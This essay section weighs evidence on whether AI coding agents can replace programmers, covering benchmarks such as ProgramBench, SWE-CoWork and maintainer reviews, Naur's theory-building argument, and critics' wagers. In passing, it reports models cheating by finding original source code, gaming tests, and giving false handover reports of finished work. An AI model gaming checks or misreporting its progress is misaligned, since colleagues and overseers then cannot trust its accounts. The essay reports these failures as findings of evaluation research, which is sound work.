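Three months before ProgramBench, Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic described a single, larger project in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (February 2026). Sixteen agents running Claude Opus 4.6 worked at the same time to write a C compiler in the language Rust. They wrote roughly 100,000 lines over nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of about $20,000. The compiler could compile the Linux operating system for three types of processor, and the compiled system started up.

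Carlini reported several defects. The compiler couldn't produce the 16-bit code that a PC needs to begin starting up, so it called GCC, the standard open-source compiler, for that part. Its assembler and linker, which turn a compiler's output into an executable, were still unreliable, and the demonstration used GCC's. The programs it compiled ran slower than GCC's, even with all of GCC's optimisations switched off. It couldn't compile some projects. Towards the end, new features and repairs kept breaking things that had worked, which suggests that the agents were near the limit of what they could manage in that codebase.

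This was easier than ProgramBench in one important way, because Carlini gave the agents extensive tests and let them see the failures, while an agent in ProgramBench has to write its own tests. When Linux wouldn't compile properly, Carlini's agents could also use GCC to narrow down which files were at fault. Carlini put a lot of work into the harness too, and it is hard to know how much of the success came from that. Yang names the project as an inspiration for ProgramBench but points out that lessons from one-off projects don't necessarily transfer, which is why his team collected 200 tasks and didn't modify the harness.

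Still, the compiler affects how to interpret ProgramBench's score of zero. Nine models failed to replace any of the 200 programs, but one of them had already written a compiler bigger than most of those programs, with a better harness and more than 1,700 times the money per program. The compiler had faults, but it mostly worked.

### Whether the models remembered the originals

All of these programs are public, and their source code was almost certainly in the models' training data. A model that had memorised gotree could reproduce it without inferring anything from its behaviour.

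Both teams looked for signs that models had memorised the programs. Epoch AI found that models rebuilt several programs with no such signs and failed on some that had them. It concludes that memorisation may have contributed to the results but didn't dominate them.

Yang and colleagues required models to write in a different language from the original, which should make it harder to repeat remembered code. The scores of Opus 4.6 and 4.7 fell noticeably, those of the three GPT models rose by 4.2%, and the rest hardly changed. The GPT models may have gained because the rule pushed them towards Python, which they handle well. These results are useful evidence against simple copying, but weaker evidence that models don't benefit from remembering a program's structure, because a model that remembers how a C program is organised can follow the same plan in Rust.

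Another reason not to worry, according to the website, is that memory clearly wasn't enough to earn a good score. That was a fair argument in May, when scores were close to zero, but it gets weaker with every program that a model completes. Somebody should repeat the language test on the models that now do well. It is somewhat reassuring that the hardest programs were FFmpeg, SQLite and PHP. They are among the best-known projects in the collection, and their code has presumably been copied and discussed more than that of most small utilities, so they shouldn't be at the bottom if scores depended mainly on memory.

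Cheating is a more practical problem. When Yang and colleagues allowed internet access but forbade models to look up the source code, a panel of nine language models judged that Claude Sonnet 4.6 had cheated on 36% of tasks, Opus 4.6 on 21% and Gemini 3 Flash on 20%. The judges disagreed on 40% to 57% of the tasks. One dispute was over whether a rule against looking on GitHub also covered SourceForge, another site that hosts code. The main test therefore has no internet connection. Even so, Snorkel AI (2026) notes that the ProgramBench team later described agents gaming the test with the internet blocked. So when an agent scores highly on either benchmark, someone needs to check how it did so.

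### The missing comparison with people

We know people can write FFmpeg because they have. But the typical ProgramBench project is almost eight years old and has had 22 contributors, who weren't trying to copy an existing program exactly. These histories don't show how much a skilled person could rebuild in six hours, or in six months, from the executable and its manual. Yang says he couldn't rebuild FFmpeg in a month, and he places ProgramBench among the benchmarks that require more than people can do in the time available.

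The failures are therefore hard to interpret, because even a good team might not reproduce PHP closely enough to pass every hidden test. Programmers are rarely asked to copy a program exactly, bugs included. Success is much easier to interpret, because a model that rebuilds a program has done something that would take a person a long time, whether or not the person would have done it perfectly.

A person might need 2 to 17 weeks to rebuild gotree, but this is an uncertain estimate. At 40 hours a week, it comes to 80 to 680 hours. Opus 4.6 had also rebuilt gotree, and METR's interval for that model's time horizon was 5 to 66 hours. Even the lowest estimate for gotree is above the top of that interval.

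Three explanations could reconcile these figures, and all are plausible. The estimate could be too high. The horizon is an average, and rebuilding a program suits models unusually well, because an agent can run the original on any input, see the output immediately, and check its own work against it thousands of times. MirrorCode's budgets are also much larger than usual. Only the first explanation would make the achievement less impressive. To choose between the three, Epoch AI could pay a few engineers to rebuild gotree, which would take each of them two weeks at the low end of the estimate. That seems reasonable for a result people cite this often.

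### What hidden tests leave out

The tests check only a program's behaviour. Yang and colleagues also examined the code of the replacements that passed at least 75% of their tests. The median replacement had 1,173 lines and 3 files, compared with 3,068 lines and 15 files in the original. The models wrote 10% to 30% as many functions as the originals had, and their functions were longer.

Shorter code can be as good as the original, which may contain features that few people use and support for machines that nobody owns any more. But these replacements could still be failing up to a quarter of their tests, so they are shorter partly because the model left work undone. A program that keeps everything in two or three files can also be hard to change, which Yang regards as the next problem. He says that a model that reached 80% by putting all its Python in single files would be meaningful progress,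 but that people could ask for more.

ProgramBench doesn't measure speed or memory use. A replacement for SQLite could return every correct answer and still be too slow to use. Carlini's compiler had a mild version of this fault, which he found only because he compared the speed of its compiled code with that of GCC's.

Some newer benchmarks grade the code itself. One listed in Snorkel AI's *Software Engineering* follows 36 problems through 196 stages and records how bloated and repetitive the code becomes. Bloat and repetition matter little in a program that nobody will change again, but most commercial software has to be changed for years, usually by people who didn't write it.

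## Working on software that other people maintain

Changing software that other people wrote and still maintain takes knowledge that often isn't in the code. For example, someone on the team may remember why the invoices go out twice in December, or which customer depends on an odd-looking report. A model that couldn't obtain or use such knowledge might do this work poorly even if it could rebuild every program in ProgramBench.

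### Naur's argument

*Programming as Theory Building* (1985), by the computer scientist Peter Naur, is the classic statement of this objection. Naur held that programmers mainly produce their own understanding of how a program deals with some part of the world, and that the code and its documentation are secondary. He called this understanding a theory, in the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's sense. People who have a theory of an activity can do it well, and they can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it.

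His main example is a compiler that one group had written and a second group wanted to extend to a slightly larger language. The second group had the full annotated code, a lot of written design discussion, and personal advice from the first group. Even so, in several major cases it proposed patches that would have destroyed the simplicity of the design, and overlooked facilities that the compiler already had and that the documentation discussed at length. The first group saw this instantly and suggested simple solutions within the existing structure. Other programmers later took over the compiler without the first group's help. About ten years on, the original structure was still visible, but the later additions had made it ineffective.

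According to Naur, the program's original programmers could see how a new demand resembled something it already handled. He thought nobody could write rules for spotting such resemblances, any more than for recognising a face or a tune. He concluded that a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up, and that a new team can't revive it from the documentation alone. In his view, the new team would usually do better to discard the code and solve the problem afresh.

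This argument, like the grounding objection, is that text leaves out something essential. But the people who misjudged the compiler were skilled programmers who had all the documents, so a model that fails in their position fails at something people can't reliably do either. The comparison with faces is also weaker now, because neural networks recognise faces without anyone having written down the rules.

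Only Naur's claim about how people acquire a theory still holds. He says that a newcomer has to work closely with people who already have the theory, much as a music student learns under a teacher. A newly hired programmer can do this over several months, but it is much less clear that an agent can.

A more recent version of the objection concerns private code. *Challenges and Paths Towards AI for Software Engineering* (2025), by Alex Gu of MIT and colleagues, lists the specialised libraries and conventions of large codebases among the obstacles. Models learn mostly from public code, so in a company's codebase they may write code that looks right but breaks an in-house rule. Most such rules can be written down, unlike the theory Naur described.

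### An agent joins a simulated company

*SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026) describes a test much closer to Naur's situation than earlier coding benchmarks are. It has 101 assignments in 101 real open-source projects, across 11 programming languages. The agent joins a simulated software company with 26 colleagues, each of whom has particular responsibilities and knows only certain things. The agent starts with a brief handover note and has to find out what to build.

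The note averages a little over 200 words (Cornelißen, 2026, *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team*). The important requirements are spread across six colleagues on average. The agent can also consult a project board, documents, old chats and past code changes, but some documents describe decisions that the company has since rejected, and others contradict the chats (Antipov, 2026, *На экзаменах гении, в офисе беспомощны. ИИ-программисты провалили более 90% рабочих задач*). A colleague may redirect a question or put off answering it. The agent has eight hours to work out the requirements, write the code, test it and hand it over.

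Hidden tests then check the result. Most published scores are based on tests that fail on the old code and should pass once the work is done. An assignment counts as finished only if the agent meets every requirement and breaks nothing that worked before.

| Model | New tests passed | Assignments finished |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.9% | 8 of 101 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 63.8% | 7 of 101 |
| Seed Evolving | 39.1% | 1 of 101 |

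None of the other eight models finished more than one assignment. Some made few attempts to gather information. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, typically sent its colleagues no messages and obtained about 2% of the requirements they held.

Claude Opus 5.5 was much better at asking. On average, 93% of its first questions about items on the project board went to the right colleague. It still obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held, partly because it often didn't follow up. In 153 of the 450 cases where a colleague asked it to wait, it never returned to the question, though Antipov notes that it often had hours left.

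The agent also often failed to correctly implement requirements it knew about. These failures accounted for 56% of the failed tests that the researchers could trace to a particular requirement. In 49 runs, the agent stopped with part of the assignment unfinished.

The most worrying problem may be inaccurate handover notes. Claude Opus 5.5 reported 826 requirements as complete, but 255 of them failed their tests. In one project it declared the work finished while its own notes listed eight unresolved tasks. A team can plan around unfinished work if it's reported accurately, but a false report leaves somebody else to discover what's missing. *sudo L7* (2026), a benchmark of work for very senior engineers, explains that a single confident claim which the work doesn't support can fail an otherwise strong attempt.

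### How 63% of tests becomes 8% of assignments

Errors compound across an assignment's requirements, as they do across the steps of a long calculation. About 69% of the requirements that Claude Opus 5.5 reported as complete passed their tests. If an assignment has eight requirements, each with an independent 69% chance of passing, all eight will pass about 5% of the time. The model finished 7% of its assignments. Eight is a guess based on spreading the 826 reported requirements evenly over 101 assignments.

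A similar gap appears in a test by the payments company Stripe, which had agents build payment integrations. Faisal (2026) reports in *Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests but Finish Fewer Than 8%* that the average score was 78.1%, but only 29.4% of runs passed every required check.

One result in SWE-CoWork is harder to explain this way. When GPT-6 Astra and Seed Evolving were given the complete requirements at the start, so that they didn't have to ask anybody, the share of new tests they passed rose by about 16 percentage points, to nearly 79% for GPT-6 Astra. But neither model finished any more assignments. If every assignment had six independent parts, a rise from 63% to 79% per part should have raised the share finished from 6% to 24%, and GPT-6 Astra would have finished about 24 assignments instead of 8.

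The assignments probably differ a lot in size. Suppose that a model always finishes eight easy ones, and that each of the other 93 has 20 independent requirements:

| Chance of getting each requirement right | Expected assignments finished, out of 101 |
|---|---|
| 60% | 8 |
| 77% | 8.5 |
| 90% | 19 |
| 97% | 59 |
| 99% | 84 |

The first two rows correspond roughly to GPT-6 Astra without and with the complete requirements. The numbers of requirements are invented, but they show that a model can do much better work without finishing more assignments. Chance could also hide a modest rise, since a result of 8 out of 101 has a standard error of nearly 3 percentage points.

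Missing information may still have mattered, but the flat result shows that information alone was not enough. This fits the finding that many failures concerned requirements the agent already knew. If the table is roughly right, the share of finished assignments will stay low for some time and then rise quickly, but the calculation doesn't show whether models will reach 97% per requirement.

### Whether people could finish the assignments

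Xuan's abstract gives no result for people, and neither do the accounts by Antipov and Cornelißen. A comparison would matter a great deal because hardly any programmer could do this work in eight hours. The reference solutions add almost 3,000 lines of code across 60 files on average, so a programmer would have to write about 375 lines an hour while also learning an unfamiliar project and interviewing six colleagues.

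A skilled programmer might finish many of the assignments in a few weeks, which would be enough to count those assignments as tasks that people can do. But the scoring is strict, and a person could also overlook one requirement out of twenty. TokenWave AI, the company behind the benchmark, could test this by hiring programmers who don't know the projects, giving them three weeks each and letting them question the same simulated colleagues. If the programmers finished half of the assignments, the models' 8% would be strong evidence of a gap, but if they finished only 15%, most of the apparent gap would come from the scoring.

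Another language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, plays all the colleagues, which is a further complication. Real colleagues might mention a requirement that nobody had asked about, or remind the agent that they still owed it an answer, but they might also be slower and less patient. Nobody yet knows how well agents' performance in this simulated office predicts their performance in a real one.

### Would a maintainer accept the change?

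The maintainers of a project have to keep working with a change long after it passes its tests. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) describes an experiment in which four maintainers from three Python projects reviewed 296 pull requests (proposed changes that a maintainer can merge or send back) written by AI agents. Nearly all of the pull requests had passed the automatic tests of SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers weren't told whether a person or an AI had written each one.

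Unusually, this study has a human baseline. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that their projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore counts a 68% acceptance rate as a score of 100%, so a model whose changes are accepted 34% of the time scores 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests.

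Some of the rejected changes had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke unrelated code or didn't fix the original problem, even though they passed the tests. The kind of failure changed as models improved. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many of the additional passing changes had poor code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved code quality.

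The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon at about 50 minutes by the automatic tests and 8 minutes by the maintainers' decisions. This is a factor of about six, or a little over two and a half doublings. At METR's doubling times for models since 2023, the horizon based on maintainers' decisions would be 11 to 14 months behind the one based on tests, if both grow at the same rate.

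The models scored lower by the maintainers' judgment than on the tests, but the evidence that this gap was widening is weak. The maintainers' scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test scores, with a standard error of 5.5 points. When METR counted only models that were the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. On one of the three projects, the maintainers' scores rose faster than the test scores.

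The conditions also favoured people, because each agent had one attempt, while human developers usually revise a change after a reviewer comments on it. METR says it has not found a fundamental limit and expects that better prompts and feedback would fix many of the faults. But the jobs were small. The human versions changed about 17 lines on average, compared with thousands in SWE-CoWork.

Cognition, the company that makes the coding agent Devin, has since built a benchmark, FrontierCode, around the maintainer's decision. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) announced the first version in *Introducing FrontierCode* in June. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the next version grades each change with hidden tests and a checklist written by maintainers that covers things like clean style and the project's conventions. Cognition released FrontierCode 2.0 in October. In November, Anthropic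 reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the highest in its comparison.

That score suggests that the best models can often satisfy a maintainer on hard problems but are far from doing so reliably. People might not score 100% either, since METR's maintainers rejected almost a third of the changes their own projects had merged. A fixed checklist should reduce such disagreements, but it can only include standards that somebody has managed to write down, and Naur would say that these leave out the most important part.

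Researchers at EURECOM, a French engineering school, found that models scored about 30 points lower when they had to follow architectural constraints, which are rules about how the parts of a program fit together. One such rule might let only one module use the database. These rules make the work harder for programmers too, so the drop suggests a weakness specific to models only if people's scores fall much less.

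### When the context comes with the task

Coding agents do much better when someone gives them the background. The data company Snowflake built a benchmark, SnowPR, from 65 changes that its engineers had reviewed and merged. Snowflake's *Benchmarking Coding Agents at Scale* explains that 62 come from one private codebase with 17 million lines of code, not counting tests. The agent gets a description of what to build and can read the guidance for coding agents that Snowflake keeps in the codebase.

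The best agent, which used Claude Opus 5, solved 62 of the 65 tasks in at least one of three attempts. This is strong evidence against the idea that models can only work on code like the public projects they trained on. Across the agents tested, 55% of attempts at changes that spanned two programming languages succeeded, compared with 80% for changes in Java alone.

Snowflake's result is weaker evidence about Naur's objection, because people had already done much of the work he cared about. Someone had noticed that each change was needed, decided what it should do and described it. The engineers also chose changes that came with enough tests, and graded the agents by those tests without asking whether a maintainer would accept the code. They counted a task as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded, which is generous when no one knows in advance which attempt to keep.

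Every, a media and software company, tested a job that required more judgment. Its document editor, Proof, kept crashing, and the part that lets several people edit at once needed a new design. According to Every's *Senior Engineer Benchmark* (2026), two senior engineers and several models each rewrote the same version of the code:

| Who rewrote it | Score |
|---|---|
| Senior engineers | 89 and 96 |
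| Claude Opus 4.7 | 33.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 63 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 91 |

Two engineers also did this task, and three successive models went from about a third of their score to roughly the same score. The comparison covers only one codebase and two engineers, so the exact numbers don't mean much. But the task is close to starting afresh, which Naur recommended for a program that nobody understands well enough to repair. Starting afresh used to be expensive. If agents make it cheap, companies may need a program's original theory less often, although someone still has to know which of its odd features customers rely on.

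### Keeping a program sound through many changes

Naur's compiler decayed over ten years of additions. Most coding benchmarks can't detect such decay because each task starts from a clean copy. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) describes a test in which an agent handles a chain of 20 requests on the same program. The models passed the last request's tests in 84% to 94% of the chains that ended with a testable program. But 29% to 55% of those chains also had a failing test from an earlier request or from the original project.

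GPT-6 Astra finished 51.1% of the chains with all the tests passing, which would mean a 97% success rate per request if each request carried the same independent risk. It finished only 36.1% without breaking anything along the way, because in some chains it broke something and later repaired it. One cause of the failures was that agents tested what they had written instead of what the user had asked for, and treated passing their own tests as proof that they had finished.

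GPT-6 Astra failed all eight attempts on 36.1% of the chains. Bad luck doesn't explain most of its failures, because if every chain had a 51.1% chance of success on each attempt, the model would almost never fail all eight. A few of these chains may contain tests that nobody could satisfy, but most of the others were probably too hard for this model with this harness. These failures are more informative than a low average because a later model can try exactly the same chains.

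There is a short trend for a similar test, the multi-stage benchmark of code bloat that Snorkel AI lists. Both models in this comparison used the same harness, though in different versions, with extra-high reasoning effort:

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Success on core tests | 70.9% | 69.4% |
| Success by the strictest standard | 14.3% | 16.3% |
| Verbosity of the code | 0.376 | 0.158 |

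By the strictest standard, the improvement was four stages out of 196, which could easily be chance. Between the same two models, the score on ARC-AGI-3's standard setup rose from 7.8% to 62.7%. So a large general improvement hardly affected success at this kind of work, though it made the code less wordy. A critic should look for flat results like this, but this one covers only one step between models, and ARC-AGI-3 scores stayed flat for longer than that before rising sharply.

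### OpenAI's own research tasks

OpenAI estimated its agents' success rates on tasks that its researchers had actually given them, which avoids some of the problems of simulated companies. Between March and October, the success rate doubled to 46% on tasks of two to four hours and rose from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents therefore did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March.

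These tasks depend on a large private codebase and on decisions that researchers may never have written down, so Naur's objection should apply to them. The increase shows that general progress does reach such work. But some kinds of work were much further ahead than others. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) gives two of the figures below, and the other three come from OpenAI's summary:

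| Kind of task | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code that runs models and serves them to users | 25% |

TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* reports figures by broader category for August to October: 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

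The difficulty of checking the work doesn't explain the low figures in the table well. A computer can test whether serving code runs and how fast, while the quality of an answer to a technical question is often a matter of opinion. Serving code may be difficult because it has to fit into a large system that many people keep changing. Or the standard for success may be lower for an answer than for code that millions of people will use.

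Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the rise in the average may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate. Suppose agents did only two kinds of task, monitoring with 79% success and serving code with 25%. If monitoring went from a quarter of the tasks to half, the average would rise from 38.5% to 52% without any improvement in the models. Changes in delegation could also lower the average, because people tend to hand over harder work as they come to trust an agent. To find out whether serving code is catching up, OpenAI would need to compare success on similar serving tasks in March and October.

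### Four explanations

Missing context is the simplest explanation for the gap between passing tests and doing the job. If this is right, today's models should do much better as soon as somebody writes down what the team knows. Snowflake's results and the 16-point gain in SWE-CoWork fit this explanation well, and developers already act on it. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) quotes one who writes documentation partly to "educate future agents". It also quotes Simon Willison, who has found that agents can follow a path through dozens of files. An agent that can read everything may need less explanation than a new employee. But missing context can't explain the requirements that Claude Opus 5.5 knew and still got wrong.

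Another possibility is that agents learn poorly on the job. A programmer who has worked on a system for a year remembers hundreds of small lessons, while a model's parameters normally stay fixed after training. If so, an agent's fiftieth change to a program should be little better than its first, unless it keeps good notes. The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* describes agents that recorded design decisions in common documents and surprising findings in a shared "field guide", which each new agent read when it started.

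Cursor's agents had to rebuild the database program SQLite from its manual. Every version of the new system passed all the tests, while an older system got stuck on conflicting changes. In January, *CooperBench* (2026) had reported that agents' success rates were 30% lower when two of them split a job than when one did both parts. Cursor's success suggests that a better harness can fix at least some coordination problems. It doesn't show that written notes can replace an experienced maintainer's judgment, because the SQLite manual already described what the program should do.

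Training may also be responsible, since developers can most easily reward models for work that a computer can grade. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. If training is the cause, agents will satisfy the checks they can see and neglect the rest. *AgentSWE* (2026) found that coding agents asked to build other agents fitted their work to the visible cases. Even the strongest averaged only 19.1 on hidden cases when building from scratch.

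If this explanation is right, the gap should also close wherever developers find a way to grade quality. Scores on FrontierCode should rise quickly now that maintainers' standards are in a form that developers can train on. The gap should persist for decisions whose results take months to appear, such as choosing a design that will be easy to extend. But OpenAI's figures for answering questions and writing serving code suggest that ease of checking isn't the only thing that matters.

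Finally, the limit could be lasting, as the programmer George Hotz argued in May 2026. Naur's essay suggests a possible cause. If a program's theory can exist only in the minds of people who work with it, better documents, notes and graders won't supply it. On this view, agents should keep failing at the same kind of work through several generations of models, even when they have everything a new employee gets. METR found that success rose at a similar pace on messier tasks, which counts against this view, though even its messiest tasks were fairly tidy. Every's results count against it more directly, but they come from a single program.

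A company could compare the four explanations with a few hundred past changes to its own software. It would assign the changes, in their original order, to both agents and newly hired programmers, and let both groups question the same colleagues. Maintainers would judge the results without knowing who wrote each one.

| Explanation | Predicted result |
|---|---|
| Missing context | Written background closes most of the gap without a better model |
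| Poor learning on the job | Agents start level with the new programmers and fall behind over the following months |
| Training on checkable work | Agents pass the tests but maintainers reject the changes, until developers train a model on maintainers' past reviews |
| A lasting limit | The gap remains after all of these changes and through several new generations of models |

The first result could come within weeks and the second within a few months. A lasting limit would take years to establish, and the company would have to keep its changes private throughout so that no model could train on them.

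## Predictions and wagers made in advance

Showing that language models have a lasting limit would take years, because each new generation has to be tested too. Critics can use those years better by predicting now which tasks models will still fail at. Several have made such predictions, and some have bet money on them.

Failures that a critic finds afterwards prove little, because some tasks will always lag behind others. Suppose that in 2029 models still fail at 5% of programming tasks. A critic who picks three tasks at random today has a 1 in 8,000 chance of being right about all of them, if the failures are independent. Three correct predictions would therefore be hard to attribute to luck.

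The critic deserves less credit for predicting failure on tasks that everybody expected to be hard. If each failure was 80% likely whether or not the critic's theory was right, all three failures would happen about half the time. The most informative predictions are ones that optimists expect to be wrong. Wagers are a good way to find them, because somebody has to put money on the other side.

### What a usable prediction has to fix

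Carlini (2025), in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, asked people who believe in a fundamental limit to commit to a specific line that models won't cross, and to admit they were wrong if models cross it. He had been wrong about a limit himself. Around 2021, he was fairly sure that training a model to predict the next token would never produce coherent answers longer than a few paragraphs. He still expected something fundamental to get in the way eventually, but had "no earthly idea" what it would be.

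One of the lines he suggested was that models could never learn a new programming language just by reading the manual. That is a good start, but two people could watch the same experiment and disagree about the result. To avoid this, a prediction has to settle five things:

- **The task.** A "new language" could be Brainfuck or something that somebody invented last week, and the programs could be ten lines long or ten thousand.
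- **The date.** No particular day can prove "never" right or "eventually" wrong.
- **The judge.** The person who decides should have nothing to gain from the result.
- **The permitted tools.** GPT-5.4 solved 6% of the Brainfuck problems when it had only prompts and feedback, and 99% as an agent. The budget matters for the same reason.
- **The required reliability.** A model that succeeds once in 20 attempts has a very different ability from one that succeeds 19 times. A sensible threshold also depends on how often skilled people succeed.

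### A forecast about being "smart"

In 2021, nost predicted that larger language models would be useful but banal. They would automate routine work with text, but they wouldn't be "smart" in any way that GPT-3, or really even GPT-2, was not. nost thought that the smallest of the new models already had most of the recent advance, and that making them larger mostly removed noise from their existing abilities.

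Nobody can evaluate the main claim, because it has no date, no judge and no definition of "smart". GPT-2 sometimes wrote text that sounded like abstract reasoning, so a defender could describe almost any later ability as a less noisy version of something GPT-2 did. Even the proof of VP ≠ VNP would then be compatible with the forecast.

nost also made the more definite prediction that models would remain weak at abstract reasoning compared with their other abilities, and would achieve little with it. This was wrong, since models now prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. The cause is still open to dispute, because nost was writing about the effects of making models larger, and much of the improvement came from further training and written reasoning. nost published the draft four months after writing it, with a note that they no longer fully supported some of its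 claims.

### Marcus's offer to Musk

In 2022, Elon Musk said he expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the power and flexibility of human intelligence, by 2029. Marcus, in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, offered to bet $100,000 against it. He listed five things that AI would not be able to do in 2029:

- follow a film
- understand a novel
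- cook in an unfamiliar kitchen
- convert arbitrary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check
- "reliably construct bug-free code of more than 10,000 lines"

The code has to come from a description in ordinary language or from conversations with a non-expert, and combining existing libraries doesn't count. Musk would win if AI could do at least three of the five tasks. Marcus added in June 2024 that a single system would have to do them.

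His main reason was what he calls the long tail. Current methods depend on large amounts of data, so they handle common situations well and rare ones badly, while people can reason about situations they have never seen. For code, this suggests that models will write programs that work in ordinary use and fail on unusual inputs. The rebuilt gotree fits that description, because the one test it failed out of 2,001 involved an unusual case in a rarely used command. But human programmers leave faults like this too, so the argument needs evidence that models leave more of them.

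Wadhwa and Marcus (2022), in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*, report that other people raised the pool to half a million dollars within days. Musk had not replied a week after the offer, so the two sides never agreed on ground rules or a judge. The forecast runs until 2029, but a system that did three of the tasks sooner would effectively refute it.

### What "bug-free" would mean

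Testing can reveal bugs in a program but can't prove that it has none. Even a function that only multiplies two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ pairs of inputs, and checking them all at a billion a second would take about 585 years. Smaller samples easily miss rare faults. A program that fails on 1 input in 10,000 has a 37% chance of passing 10,000 random tests.

People rarely meet this standard either, which is why widely used programs still get bug fixes decades after their release. If faults occur independently at a steady rate, this is how careful a programmer would have to be:

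| Average rate of faults | Chance that a 10,000-line program has none |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 lines | 0.005% |
| 1 in 10,000 lines | 37% |
| 1 in 100,000 lines | 90% |

Even an exceptionally careful team that averaged only one fault per 10,000 lines would miss Marcus's target more often than not. If "bug-free" means no faults at all, people can't do the task reliably, and a model's failure wouldn't be evidence of a gap between people and models.

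"Bug-free" could also mean as reliable as good professional work. ProgramBench and MirrorCode suggest that models can already reach or approach that standard on some programs of more than 10,000 lines, though the agents in those tests had a working original to copy. Marcus and an opponent could therefore each believe they had won after looking at the same program.

A mathematical proof can rule out whole classes of faults, but it needs a formal specification, and Marcus's condition starts from ordinary language. If the library with the unusual late fees forgets to mention its exception for children, a program that charges a child follows the instructions but does the wrong thing, and a judge would have to decide whether that is a bug. Marcus also gives no number for "reliably", and nearly all professional programs use code libraries, so the judge would have to decide how much use of them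 counts as gluing.

A usable version of Marcus's bet might work as follows, though the numbers are only suggestions. On 31 December 2029, an agent that anybody can buy gets 20 written specifications, each for a program of more than 10,000 lines. Professional teams get the same specifications. The agent and the teams may use a programming language's standard library and ask the customer questions. Independent testers then spend a month looking for faults without knowing who wrote which program. Marcus loses if, in at least 16 of the 20 cases, the number of serious faults in the agent's program is no higher than in the team's.

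### The Marcus–Brundage wager

In December 2024, Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, agreed to bet against Marcus. Marcus and Brundage list ten tasks in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, and Brundage wins if AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027. They dropped the earlier cooking task because Brundage had paid less attention to robotics, but kept the one about bug-free code in almost the same words. If Marcus loses, he gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses, and if Brundage loses, he gives $20,000 to one that Marcus chooses.

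These terms are much better than those of the 2022 offer. They set a firm date, and a panel that both men accept will decide the outcome. Each task may use about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort, which is generous compared with the $20,000 that Carlini's C compiler cost. The proof-conversion task now requires success on 20 out of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics.

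The panel's job is still hard because the judges may have to estimate what an untried system could do. They can count a task as feasible even if no system has attempted it, for example because the task has no commercial value. The ten tasks shouldn't need ten completely separate systems, but some tailoring is fine. The meaning of "bug-free" is as unclear as before.

The wager is also a poor test of programming alone. Three of the tasks are to produce Pulitzer-calibre books, Oscar-calibre screenplays and Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries. Brundage loses if models fail more than two tasks, so he could lose on those three alone even if a model wrote flawless software. The odds are hard to interpret as well. Someone who stakes ten times as much as his opponent normally needs a better than 91% chance of winning to expect a profit, but both men have promised to donate their stakes whoever wins.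 The announcement gives no technical reason for expecting either result, so the outcome won't support any particular theory of what models lack.

Nobody can settle the wager yet. At the end of 2025, Marcus wrote in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026* that no system had solved more than four of the tasks, and maybe none. *2025 in AI predictions*, which scores forecasts by many people, says that no system had done four, but that AI could perhaps pass the reading task. In the year since then, models have learned the unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3 and proved VP ≠ VNP, which probably helps Brundage. But the games are simple, and a panel might not count a theorem as a Nobel-calibre scientific discovery.

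### A Bear Case

Thane Ruthenis (2025) made a broader set of predictions that March in *A Bear Case*. He expected none of the known ways of improving language models to lead to AGI. He thought that reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for good answers, would make models reliable in some fixed settings, but that it would "not meaningfully generalize beyond domains with easy verification."

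His explanation was that a model can solve only the problems whose solutions were in its training data, and problems very similar to those. A model may therefore manage only one of two tasks that are so alike that anybody who can do one can do the other. He also thought that models fail when a task becomes much more complicated than the templates they have memorised, and gave the example of software agents that break down in complex codebases.

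That example no longer holds, because the best agent in Snowflake's test solved 62 of 65 tasks, nearly all of them in a private codebase of 17 million lines. Ruthenis also predicted that GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 would bring subtle improvements and meaningless jumps on benchmarks. Going by model names, he was wrong, because GPT-6 Astra can do about a working week's worth of software work half the time. But he was describing models at roughly 1,000 and 10,000 times the scale, and OpenAI's names may not correspond to those scales, so he could reasonably say that his prediction hasn't been tested.

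His claim about easy verification is harder to judge because "meaningfully" has no threshold, so both sides can say the evidence supports them. METR's researchers found that none of the AI tests that models designed for them were useful, which supports his claim. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 72% of requests to answer technical questions, even though the quality of an answer is partly a matter of opinion, which counts against it.

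Ruthenis added that his other predictions might no longer hold if mathematics were solved, though he didn't expect longer reasoning to achieve this. Models have since solved several famous problems, but others, such as P versus NP, are still open. He did not say how much mathematics would be enough, so it is unclear whether the exception now applies. His openness about his doubts makes the essay more credible as a record of what he believed, but it doesn't make his predictions easier to score.

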